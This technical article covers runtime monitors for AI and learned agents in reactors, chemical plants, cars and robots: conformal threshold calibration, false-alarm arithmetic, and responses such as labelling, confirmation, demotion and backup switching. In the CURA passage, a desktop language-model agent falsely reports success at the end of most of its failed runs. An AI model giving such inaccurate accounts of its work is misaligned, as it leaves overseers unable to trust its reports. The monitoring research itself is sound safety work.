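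This design fixes much of the mismatch between the two models because the surrogate's data now come from the agent's own test record. A situation unfamiliar to the surrogate is therefore one in which nobody has tested this agent. That warning is relevant even if the agent is a language model, whatever its original training text contained. In the 110% example, the surrogate would have learned that the agent tends to order too little flow and would predict the thin margin before the order arrived.

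An outcome predictor still needs a good uncertainty estimate, because it can extrapolate as confidently as any other network. Israelsen and colleagues worked out how to compute only the first two of their five factors. They leave the other three to future work, including the validity of the model and data, which is the factor closest to familiarity. The test runs come from a simulator, so any errors in the simulator affect them, and they need to include enough failures for the surrogate to learn from. Each new version of the agent needs new runs, because the old ones record the previous version's decisions.

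## How high should uncertainty be before a recommendation is flagged?

The right threshold varies between plants. It depends on how often the agent is wrong at each level of uncertainty, how much harm an unflagged error could do, what happens after a flag, and how much time remains to act. Engineers choose the threshold using calibration data that the surrogate wasn't trained on. Surrogates are less uncertain on their own training data, so a threshold based on that data would be too low and cause too many false alarms.

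### A high percentile of familiar scores

The simplest method is to run the surrogate on familiar calibration cases and flag any recommendation whose uncertainty is above, say, the 99th percentile for those cases. If ten of 1,000 familiar cases have an uncertainty above 10 °C, a threshold of 10 °C flags about 1% of familiar situations. The method needs no examples of failure, but it doesn't account for how well the agent performs.

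A percentile from a small sample is also slightly too low on average. With 100 scores and a 5% target, the plain rule sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score, which a new familiar score exceeds 5.9% of the time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a paper on a failure detector for robots, uses an uncorrected percentile and treats the resulting error rate as approximate.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

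If engineers can test the agent in a simulator and check each recommendation, they can pick the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

*C = c_miss × misses + c_false × false alarms*

The table shows results for a hypothetical test of 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsound. Each false alarm adds 1 unit to the penalty, and the last three columns give the total penalty if each miss adds 10, 100 or 1,000 units.

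| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Miss = 10 | Miss = 100 | Miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 1,500 | 5 | 1,550 | 2,000 | **6,500** |
| 10 °C | 400 | 15 | 550 | **1,900** | 15,400 |
| 15 °C | 100 | 30 | **400** | 3,100 | 30,100 |
| 20 °C | 20 | 55 | 570 | 5,520 | 55,020 |

The best threshold drops from 15 °C to 5 °C as misses become more expensive. Engineers can reach the same answer by measuring how the agent's error rate rises with the score. A flag is worth raising when

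*p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)*

where *p* is the probability that the recommendation is unsound. In the example, *p* is 0.06% for scores below 5 °C, 0.9% between 5 and 10 °C, 4.8% between 10 and 15 °C, 24% between 15 and 20 °C, and 69% above that. If a miss costs 100 units, the break-even value is 1/101, just under 1%, so flags should start at 10 °C. If *p* hardly rose with the score, no threshold would help. The familiarity monitor for runway images had this problem on ordinary images.

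The break-even value also depends on what a flag triggers. Suppose a miss does 1,000 units of harm, an unnecessary operator check does 1, and an unnecessary shutdown does 200. The break-even values are then 0.1% for a warning and 17% for a shutdown. With the same agent and surrogate, the monitor should warn when uncertainty reaches 5 °C and shut the plant down only when it reaches 15 °C.

The calculation is reliable only if unsound recommendations are about as common in the test as in real operation. If they were ten times rarer in the plant, the best threshold with a miss weighted at 100 would be 15 °C instead of 10 °C. False alarms also aren't all equally harmful. At one recommendation a minute, the 5 °C threshold would raise about 230 flags a day. *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for language-model agents in predictive maintenance, names nuisance alarms as the reason operators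 switch off condition monitoring.

Researchers without cost figures often maximise the F1 score instead, which combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. In the table, F1 is highest at 20 °C (0.55), where the monitor misses 55 of the 100 unsound recommendations. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) gives both an F1-based threshold and one calibrated to catch a chosen share of true events, because a miss often does more harm than a false alarm in safety-critical work.

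### The conformal rule

Conformal calibration corrects the percentile so that the false-alarm target holds for any sample size. It assumes only that the new score and the *n* calibration scores are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely.

1. Sort the *n* calibration scores from smallest to largest.
2. Add a new familiar score. It is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks.
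3. It exceeds the *k*-th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top *n* + 1 − *k* ranks, so the probability is (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1). Ties can only lower it.
4. To keep that probability at or below *α*, choose the smallest whole number *k* that is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*).

The threshold is therefore

*τ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest calibration score*

For *n* = 999 and *α* = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest uncertainty value. Ten of the 1,000 possible ranks lie above it, which gives exactly 1%. This result does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the surrogate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the same rule for detecting outliers.

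The calibration sample can be too small for the target. A 1% target needs at least 99 scores. With only 50, the formula sets the threshold at the 51st smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises a flag. *ConfGuard* had this problem with 50 calibration engines.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar cases the monitor misses. A monitor that assigned random scores would also flag 1% of familiar cases, but it would catch only 1% of unfamiliar ones.

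The rule also limits false alarms only in part. If the calibration data are familiar situations, it limits flags in familiar situations, but a sound recommendation in an unfamiliar one can still set off the monitor. LADDR raised many false alarms of this kind in the unseen EBR-II accidents. Engineers can calibrate on sound recommendations instead, but then the limit holds only if new sound recommendations resemble the old ones.

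The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible calibration sets, but a plant has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that the true rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution. With 999 scores and a 1% target, the rate has about a 7% chance of exceeding 1.5%. The relative spread is roughly 1/√(*nα*), where *n* is the number of scores and *α* is the target rate, so about 1,000 scores are enough for a 10% target but leave a spread of nearly a third at 1%. In a robotics test reported in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), the target was 4% and the rate for the calibration set in use was 4.4%.

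A slightly higher threshold fixes this. Using the 994th smallest of the 999 scores instead of the 990th keeps the true rate at or below 1% with more than 90% confidence. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) both include a similar margin. With the higher threshold, the monitor catches somewhat fewer real shifts.

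The flag rate can also be low on average but high in one operating mode. Suppose start-ups make up 5% of the calibration data and produce all the scores above the threshold. If the overall flag rate is 1%, the monitor would flag 20% of start-up checks and none at steady power. Setting a separate threshold for each mode fixes this, but a 1% target then requires at least 99 calibration scores per mode.

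### Calibrating on failures instead

Engineers can use the same ranking argument to limit misses if they have examples of unsound recommendations. With *N* examples and a permitted miss rate *ε*, the monitor flags any score at or above the ⌊(*N* + 1)*ε*⌋-th smallest. For 50 examples and a 10% limit, that is the fifth smallest, and a new unsound recommendation scores below it at most 5 times in 51. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) showed that about 1/*ε* examples are enough. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that *N* examples can't support a limit below 1/(*N* + 1), which is about 3.8% for 25 examples.

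In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to test pilots. They simulated an aircraft with randomly varied parameters until they had 50 unsafe runs, then calibrated an alert to come at least 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reached its limit. Across ten such datasets, each tested on 500 runs, the measured miss rate stayed below the permitted one. But a quarter of a second is close to a simple human reaction time, and a control room would need far more warning.

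The limit holds only for failures like those in the sample, which came from a simulator. A familiarity monitor is meant for situations nobody simulated, and there are no examples of those to rank. The two rules can also conflict. If a 10% miss limit requires a threshold of 6 °C or lower and a 1% false-alarm limit requires 12 °C or higher, no threshold meets both, and the engineers need a better signal.

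### Fourteen false flags a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high, because real shifts are rare and checks are frequent. Suppose the monitor checks once a minute, a real shift is present in 1 check per 1,000, and the monitor detects 90% of real shifts.

- There are 1,440 checks a day, of which about 1,438.6 are familiar and 1.4 are not.
- The monitor flags 1% of the familiar checks, or about 14.4 a day.
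- It flags 90% of the others, or about 1.3 a day.

Only 1.3 of the 15.7 daily flags are true, or about 8%. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.09%, and the conformal rule would then need at least 1,100 calibration scores. At one check a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 864 false flags a day.

A common remedy is to raise the alarm only after several high scores in a row. If checks were independent, the probability of three consecutive false flags would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which would mean about one false alarm every two years. The monitor would still catch 73% of real shifts within their first three checks.

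But consecutive checks are not independent, because a plant changes little in a minute. A thermocouple that reads slightly high now will probably still read high at the next check. Suppose 80% of false flags are followed by another at the next check. The 14.4 false flags a day then come in about three spells, each lasting five checks on average. Since 64% of these spells last three checks or more, the operator gets nearly two false alarms a day instead of one every two years.

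Real shifts also come in spells. If each lasts 20 minutes, the rate in the example works out to one shift every two weeks, against about 26 false alarms in the same time. Requiring persistence still helps, since it removes more than a third of the false spells, but engineers should measure the benefit on continuous recordings because multiplying the probabilities greatly overstates it.

Even if the situations were independent, their checks would share a calibration set. If that set happens to give a low threshold, every later check is slightly too likely to raise a flag. The effect can be large when a monitor pools many checks. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's method, a standard way to combine evidence from separate tests. With three times as many new cases as calibration scores, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of about 20%.

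### Calibrating on whole runs

Engineers can treat a whole run as one case, which avoids assuming that its checks are independent. They record the highest score in each familiar run and apply the conformal rule to those scores. At most a fraction *α* of new familiar runs should then have any false alarms. If the threshold is instead set for each check, with a 1% false-alarm rate, 63% of runs with 100 independent checks have at least one false alarm.

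A single limit for the whole run can be too loose at times when scores are normally low. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore uses a limit that follows the average score of successful robot runs over time, plus a calibrated margin, and still bounds false alarms per run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tested a simpler limit that treats each moment separately, which raised more false alarms. It also found that requiring two signals to agree, one based on the robot's observations and one on its actions, still caught 91% of failures. A variant that caught every failure raised false alarms very often.

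In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated a world model's epistemic uncertainty in two stages, taking a high percentile of the scores within each run and then applying the conformal rule across runs. Their guarantee allows a small share of the steps in a familiar run to exceed the threshold, so one noisy reading doesn't count against the whole run.

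Their results also show how sensitive the outcome can be to the threshold. In a simulated driving task, the system recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones with the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%, while lowering it by the same amount cut the share of safe states recognised only to 85%. An engineer who is unsure where to set the threshold should use test data to find where recognition of unsafe states drops sharply, and stay below that point.

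### Warning time in a vehicle study

The threshold also affects how early a recommendation is flagged. Suppose the surrogate's uncertainty is 4 °C when pump 1 begins to fail and grows by 0.5 °C per second. A 10 °C threshold raises the flag after 12 seconds, which leaves 41 seconds before the fuel temperature peaks. A 20 °C threshold raises it after 32 seconds, which leaves 21. If the backup controller needs 25 seconds to cool the core, the 20 °C threshold raises the flag too late, no matter how few false alarms it causes.

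Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, measured warning time for two simulated cars. Their monitor does not score familiarity. A learned model predicts the car's next five positions, and the monitor calculates how far the car will stay outside a minimum distance from any obstacle. It raises an alarm if this predicted clearance is smaller than an allowance *C* for prediction error. They compared four ways to set *C*:

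- Point prediction trusts the model and sets *C* to zero.
- Conformal prediction takes *C* from errors on familiar calibration runs.
- Robust conformal prediction adds room for a distribution shift up to a stated size.
- Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts *C* during the run, as true clearances become known.

The adaptive method works by changing its permitted error rate *δₜ* after each step:

*δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)*

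Here *eₜ* is 1 if the latest prediction error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it did not. Each such error lowers *δₜ* by 0.0045, which makes *C* larger and the monitor more cautious. Each success raises *δₜ* by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one error.

The table gives the average warning before a violation, in time steps. The most possible is five.

| Method | Small car, familiar | Five of 21 lidar rays missing | Lidar noise | Race car, familiar | Five other cars instead of one |
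|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | 2.75 | 2.91 | 4.02 | 4.84 | 4.16 |
| Conformal | 3.30 | 3.13 | 4.49 | 4.89 | 4.52 |
| Robust conformal | 4.17 | 2.83 | 3.61 | 4.53 | 4.08 |
| Adaptive conformal | 4.50 | 3.11 | 4.80 | 4.87 | 4.88 |
| Adaptive, with retraining | – | 4.75 | 4.89 | – | 4.93 |

Robust conformal prediction gave less warning than plain point prediction in all three shifted settings. Its guarantee did not apply because the shifts were larger than it allows. With noisy lidar, the adaptive method caught 96% of violations, compared with 79% for point prediction, but only 61% of its alarms were correct, compared with 97% for point prediction.

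With missing lidar rays, adapting the allowance caught 56% of violations, the same as the ordinary conformal rule. Retraining the prediction model on runs where it had made large errors raised the figure to 94%, so the weak point was the model, and none of the allowances tested made up for it. However, retraining needs data from the new conditions, which isn't available when a car first encounters them.

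The adaptive guarantee holds for any shift, but only as an average over time. With these settings, the share of errors over *T* steps is at most 0.1 + 21/*T*. This bound is about 20% for 200 steps, the small car's longest run, and takes 2,100 steps to come within one percentage point of the 10% target. Errors can also cluster at the worst moments. Lin, Dutta and colleagues saw sudden drops in performance in hard-to-drive places, such as sharp corners.

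A familiarity monitor should not apply the adaptive rule directly to uncertainty scores. During a lasting shift, the rule would raise the threshold until only 10% of scores exceeded it, so the flags would mostly stop while the plant was still in unfamiliar conditions. The rule suits a quantity that can soon be measured, such as clearance or the next temperature.

### An alarm with a certified false-alarm rate

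Evidence about an agent often builds up slowly over a run. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) calibrates an alarm for this case, using a language-model agent that carries out desktop tasks such as editing spreadsheets. The agent completed 290 of 361 tasks, but it reported success at the end of 64 of its 71 failed runs.

At each step, CURA combines six signals into one score. The signals include the number of words the agent generates, phrases such as "going in circles", and the error of a small model that predicts the next screen. That model resembles a surrogate, except that it ignores the agent's action. CURA keeps a cumulative sum of the score and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *θ*.

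To choose *θ*, Kumar and colleagues used a procedure called Learn-then-Test:

1. Set aside successful runs that played no part in fitting the signals.
2. Start with a very high *θ* and count how many of these runs would set off the alarm.
3. Use an exact binomial test to check whether the count is low enough to rule out a true false-alarm rate above *α*, at 95% confidence.
4. If it is, lower *θ* and repeat. Stop at the first failure and keep the last *θ* that passed.

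For instance, with 290 calibration runs and a 10% target, at most 20 runs (6.9%) may set off the alarm. This limit is below 10% to allow for an unlucky sample.

The resulting guarantee covers only false alarms, and it assumes that future successful runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The number of failures the alarm catches is measured empirically, with no guarantee.

| Permitted false alarms | Measured false alarms | Failures caught | Median warning |
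|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

In any given run, lowering *θ* can make the alarm earlier but never later. The strictest setting seems to give the longest warning only because of a selection effect, since it catches only drawn-out failures.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of the successful runs. The false-alarm rate on unseen runs exceeded its target in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits for the three settings, close to the 5% that the method allows. At the 10% setting, the alarm caught 41% of failures, compared with 34% for an alarm that only counts steps. It caught 61% of failures in tasks that involve several applications and none of the five in document editing and media playback. The failures it missed were typically short, normal-looking runs that ended with the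 agent confidently reporting success.

The best threshold depends on the response to an alarm, and one that is far too low for stopping the agent can be a good one for getting it help. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, stopping every flagged run would have cut the share of completed tasks from 80.3% to 64.3%. In reruns of the tasks where a stronger model stepped in after an alarm, the share instead rose to 84.5%, partly because those tasks got a second attempt.

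Another approach lets the monitor check its evidence at every step while keeping the chance of a false alarm over the whole run within a set limit. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and makes a series of bets that the run is not normal. If the run is normal, the bets are fair or worse, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 and triggers an alarm is at most 1 in 10. In CURA, this version had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% at the 10% setting but caught fewer failures. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a threshold that can start low and rise during the run, and studies how its shape affects the tradeoff between prompt detection and unnecessary alarms.

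### When to set the threshold again

A threshold applies only to the surrogate, agent and way of running the plant for which it was set. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planning model and left the monitor unchanged, the false-alarm rate tripled. The new agent was better, but its successful runs no longer looked like the ones used to set the threshold.

Engineers should recalibrate after any of these changes:

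- They retrain the surrogate. A new ensemble may disagree by 3 °C where the old one disagreed by 6 °C, so the old threshold has a different meaning.
- They retrain or replace the agent, which may visit other states and make errors at other scores.
- They repair or replace equipment or sensors, or run the plant in a new pattern.
- They change what a flag triggers. The scores stay the same, but the costs don't.

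If only the mix of familiar conditions changes, the old scores can be reused with new weights. For example, if 80% of the calibration data come from full power and 20% from half power, but the plant will now split its time equally between the two, each full-power score gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each half-power score gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is then a percentile of the weighted scores. Reweighting works only for conditions that already have scores in the calibration data.

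For slow drift, *A Gentle Introduction* suggests giving recent scores more weight, for example by reducing the weight by 1% with each step into the past. The effective sample is then only about 200 scores, however long the record, which is small for a 1% target. The threshold also adjusts as a pump wears, so a worn pump gradually comes to count as normal. A safer practice is to keep the threshold fixed, watch the daily number of flags, and investigate when it leaves the expected range.

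Engineers need to check new calibration data before using them. If they recalibrate during an undetected fault, the high scores from that fault raise the threshold, and the fault may no longer be flagged. Recalibrating also doesn't change the surrogate's predictions, so after a pump replacement that changes how the plant responds, engineers have to update the surrogate first and then calibrate on runs that are in neither the old nor the new training data.

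## What should happen after a flag if the agent stays in control?

The right threshold depends partly on what a flag triggers, which could be an operator check, a shutdown or something else. The table lists the main responses in order of how much authority they take from the agent.

| Response | What happens to the recommendation | Time it needs | What has to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the flag | It goes ahead | None | Someone who reads the log |
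| Label the recommendation | It goes ahead unless an operator withdraws it | Long enough for a person to notice, judge and act | A known alternative action |
| Ask for confirmation | It waits for an operator | The operator's decision time | A default for when nobody answers |
| Run a slower physics calculation | It waits for the result | The simulator's run time | A simulator that is valid in the unfamiliar conditions, and a default for late results |
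| Restrict the size of actions | It goes ahead in reduced form | Almost none | Limits within which even a bad action does little harm |
| Demote the proposal | Another candidate takes its place | Time to score the alternatives | At least one acceptable alternative |
| Switch to a backup | The monitor discards it | Time for the backup to recover the plant | A backup that works from the plant's present state |

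A purely advisory monitor can only log and label. Asking for confirmation, running a calculation, and restricting or demoting the agent all let it keep proposing actions, but it no longer decides alone which ones reach the plant.

A response that looks cautious can still do harm. In the EBR-II accident, the safe action is a large one. The agent orders 150% speed from pump 2 ten seconds after the fault begins, and without any action the fuel temperature peaks about 43 seconds later. An operator who takes a minute to confirm the order is too late, so the outcome depends on what the system does by default. If it waits, the fuel reaches 698.8 °C, above its 685 °C limit. A five-minute physics simulation would also finish too late. Limiting each change in pump speed to 10 percentage points would reduce the order to 110%, which may still leave the fuel above the limit.

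Limiting the size of actions makes more sense in steady operation, where a small move leaves time to see how the plant responds. But small moves also provide very little evidence for a residual check.

The response can also depend on the action. A flagged change in pump speed might go ahead with a label because the agent can reverse it a second later. A flagged order to open a relief valve should wait for confirmation if the plant can tolerate the delay.

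### Plants that cannot simply stop

Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that shutting down a chemical plant loses production and that safety incidents concentrate in the shutdown and restart phases. A false flag that shuts the plant down therefore creates a hazard where there was none, which is a good reason to prefer an advisory monitor in chemical plants.

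Alhazmi tested how much authority a language model could safely have over such a plant, using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation derived from a real chemical process. The model worked above the ordinary controllers. It could change their setpoints within limits, turn on protective control loops that engineers had built in advance, run an audited procedure, do nothing, or order a shutdown, but it could not move a valve directly. Software checked the size and frequency of each proposed action. For setpoint changes and newly activated loops, it also simulated the next six hours and rejected the proposal if it would trip the plant and doing nothing would not. The model then had one chance to revise.

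In 39 simulated episodes of up to 48 hours, the plant tripped 15 times under the ordinary controllers alone. Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes without ordering a shutdown. A fixed table of rules, given the same tools, also prevented all 15 trips, so the ready-to-use protective loops explain much of the improvement.

This plant also allows far more time to respond than the reactor does. In one scenario, a pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours, and the plant tripped at about 6 hours if nobody intervened. The roughly three hours in between are enough for an operator to read a flag, run a detailed simulation and discuss the result.

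The simulation check contributed little. It never rejected one of Sonnet-5's proposals, and when Alhazmi removed every check, the model still kept the plant within limits in all 39 episodes. Three of the 156 episodes across four model configurations ended in a trip despite the checks. In one, GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and a vessel drained to its lower limit after 16.5 hours. Each action was acceptable on its own, and the simulator predicted that the actions were safe because it had no information about the true disturbance.

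A physics calculation run after a familiarity flag can fail in the same way if the simulator leaves out whatever made the situation unfamiliar. The operator will then be relying on a wrong result.

The models also acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action, and in 41 of those the plant was not harmed. A false alarm may therefore be tolerable if it causes only a small, bounded adjustment, even in a plant where a false shutdown would be unacceptable.

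### Will anyone act in time?

An advisory flag protects the plant only if someone notices it, takes it seriously and still has time to choose a better action. Frequent false flags make all three less likely. If each of the 14 or so false flags a day in the earlier example takes five minutes to investigate, that is about 70 minutes of work a day. Twenty such monitors would create about 23 hours of work a day.

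Field studies of robot teams point to a similar limit on attention. Grosvenor and colleagues cite trials in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold. The supervisors were directing robots rather than reading uncertainty estimates, so the trials provide little evidence about how far people trust a flag. But they do suggest that an already busy operator has little capacity for another stream of warnings.

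Standard alarm design can reduce the repetition. In Alhazmi's plant, an alarm starts only after a reading has stayed past its limit for some time, and it clears only once the reading has moved well back inside. Calls to the language model must be at least 15 minutes apart. A flag display could use the same rules, although each delay shortens the time left to act.

A label should also describe the problem so that operators don't have to work it out for themselves. "Pump 1 is failing faster than in any training run; temperature forecast unreliable" is more useful than "out-of-distribution". Alhazmi's language model at first received the target for the product's composition next to the measured value. In one scenario, it took no action in any of three runs, although the product was 13.6 percentage points from its target. When the software also calculated and displayed the difference, the model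 acted in all three runs and the error fell to 0.2 points. Operators may not behave like a language model, however.

Rather than wait for an operator to notice a label, an agent can call for help. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark called YRC-Bench for deciding when it should. At every step, a rule chooses whether the agent or an expert acts, and it can later hand control back to the agent. The agent has mastered its training tasks, but the test tasks differ, and the expert is not available during training. The score is

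*score per step = task reward − α × average reward per step*

where the second term applies only when the expert acts. The factor *α* ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, leaving everything to the expert earns about nothing, so a good rule has to call selectively.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should call an expert for help, including OOD detectors and calling at random. They tested them in 19 environments, which were grid mazes, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks. No method was consistently the best, and a large performance gap remained between these methods and a rule trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the simple form of the rules the methods could learn. A fixed threshold on uncertainty is about as simple as such a rule can be, so it may not trigger calls for help at the right moments.

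The benchmark's method for choosing a rule before deployment would also work for a plant. It involves training a deliberately weak agent on only some of the tasks and having the full agent stand in for the expert. Engineers could train a weak pump controller on part of the accident set, have the full controller stand in for the operator, and see which threshold gives the best results. However, the benchmark's experts take over at the next time step, whereas a human operator would first have to work out what is going on.

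### Handing control to a backup

A switching monitor, which follows the Simplex pattern, doesn't have to wait for a person. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* tests such a monitor, SODA-MPC, on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part, then plans again.

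An ensemble of ten small networks predicts the pedestrian's path, and the car normally plans around the average prediction. If the networks disagree by more than a calibrated threshold, the car instead avoids every point the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed. It repeats the check each time it plans, so it can return to normal driving once the disagreement no longer exceeds the threshold.

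Each method had 20 simulations. Some pedestrians followed paths recorded from real people. Others walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car, as if to fake an insurance claim. The main results were:

- SODA-MPC had no collisions with either kind of pedestrian, and got past the ordinary ones in 60% of runs.
- A car that always trusted the ensemble got past the ordinary pedestrians in 70% of runs, but hit the ones who charged.
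- A car that always used the cautious plan never hit anyone, but it also failed to reach its destination.

Switching therefore combined most of one controller's performance with the other's safety. But with only 20 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 14% even though there were no collisions, and the difference between 60% and 70% could be chance.

SODA-MPC relies on its cautious plan being safe whenever the flag comes. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, 2023) point out that a backup can create a new hazard. For example, a delivery drone that loses its vision and lands immediately may come down on a busy road.

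Their controller therefore makes two plans at every step. One continues the task, and the other brings the vehicle to a state where it can stay safe without the unreliable sensor. Both plans start with the same action, so the emergency plan still works if the alarm sounds one step later. When their simulated drone had to cross a road, it slowed down and did not cross until it had a plan for landing safely on the far side.

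They tested the full system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. It had been trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings and could fail in rain, snow or darkness. The emergency plan was to brake to a stop. The alarm went off when an autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeded a threshold, which they calibrated on 100 runs that included real failures of the network.

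In 900 further runs, the share of missed failures stayed within the permitted limit at every setting. With a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where it braked, it would otherwise have left the runway. But once the aircraft has stopped, the system has no way to return to normal operation.

The same idea can help an advisory monitor. Engineers could restrict the agent at all times to actions from which an operator could still recover the plant. This limits the agent even when there is no flag, but it makes an operator's late response more likely to work.

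The SODA-MPC and taxiing results all come from simulation. Seo and colleagues also tested their safety filter on a real robot. The filter learns its backup actions inside a world model and applies these rules at each step:

1. If the world model predicts that the proposed action is safe, and its epistemic uncertainty is below the calibrated threshold, the action goes ahead.
2. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a backup action.
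3. If the backup action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for human help.

In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives the results from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
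| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The epistemic version halved the failure rate but overrode more than a third of the agent's actions. If the filter had labelled those actions instead, an operator would have faced just as many warnings. The version based on total uncertainty had slightly fewer failures, but it was so cautious that the robot often didn't finish.

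In the hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. The training data were 720 recorded attempts, 90 of which failed. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 sequences of commands that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the full filter, and in 82% with a filter that guarded against only the recorded kinds of failure and ignored uncertainty.

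This is strong evidence that the uncertainty term prevents failures on a physical machine. But every replayed sequence was bad, so the test doesn't show how often the filter would interrupt a competent player. The robot can also stop safely because a Jenga tower stays put while someone comes to help, whereas the reactions in a chemical plant would continue during that wait.

### Did detection make a robot arm safer?

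A detector can have an excellent AUROC and still raise its flags too late for any response. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured this on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The agent controlling the arm, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. They then changed the box in five ways, ran the agent 100 times with each change, and counted a run as dangerous if the box fell off the table or dropped more than 10 cm.

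Their backup was to freeze the arm. They replayed each dangerous run from identical starting conditions, freezing the arm earlier each time until the box no longer fell. This gave the latest moment at which a flag could have helped.

The table shows the results for the paper's best detector, which compares each new state with a learned model's prediction. Its threshold is the 99th percentile of scores from ordinary runs.

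| Change | AUROC | Runs with a drop | Preventable by freezing | Warning needed, in steps | Drops flagged in time | Drop-free runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 | 75% | 52% |
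| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 | 29% | 100% |

The moving box has one of the highest AUROCs but the lowest share of drops flagged in time. The low share is partly due to the backup, which freezes the arm. That could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops, so even a perfect detector would have flagged 40% in time. A better backup might have saved more runs with the same flags.

Haider and colleagues did not run the detector and the backup together, so they did not directly measure whether the whole system became safer. The replays suggest that freezing the arm at every flag would have prevented many of the drops but also stopped most of the runs in which nothing fell. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is very sensitive but a poor guide to whether a situation is dangerous.

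But some of those apparent false alarms were useful. The agent moved the large box to its target in only 14 of 100 runs, so it failed in at least 34 of the 48 runs without a drop. An operator would want to know about those failures even though nothing fell. With the heavy box, at least 52 of the 70 drop-free runs succeeded, so flags on those runs really were false alarms.

The type of change also affected which detector worked best. A detector that measured the distance to familiar states flagged 92% of the drops early enough when the box started near the table's edge, but only 10% when the box was heavier. The added weight was a dynamics shift, which showed up in the arm's readings only after the arm had begun to lift.

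The table also shows why an advisory flag would not have helped here. On average, the arm had to freeze 10 to 20 steps before the drop became dangerous. At 25 steps a second, that is less than one second, which is too little time for a person to respond to even a well-designed display.

### Demoting a proposal in GURU's reactor design

Demotion acts without waiting for a person, and it can leave the agent running. Grosvenor and colleagues propose it for a small transportable reactor of about 100 kilowatts, which would run for long periods with a supervisor at a distance. Rotating drums around the core control its power. In the proposed design, GURU handles each control decision as follows:

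1. A learned model proposes and ranks movements of the drums.
2. A second layer compares each proposal and its predicted state with the live state of the reactor. If the prediction error exceeds a threshold, it demotes the proposal before the proposal can take effect.
3. A simplified physics model, certified for a known range of conditions, simulates about 100 variations of the action. It vetoes any action that breaks a limit on reactivity, fuel temperature or heat removal.
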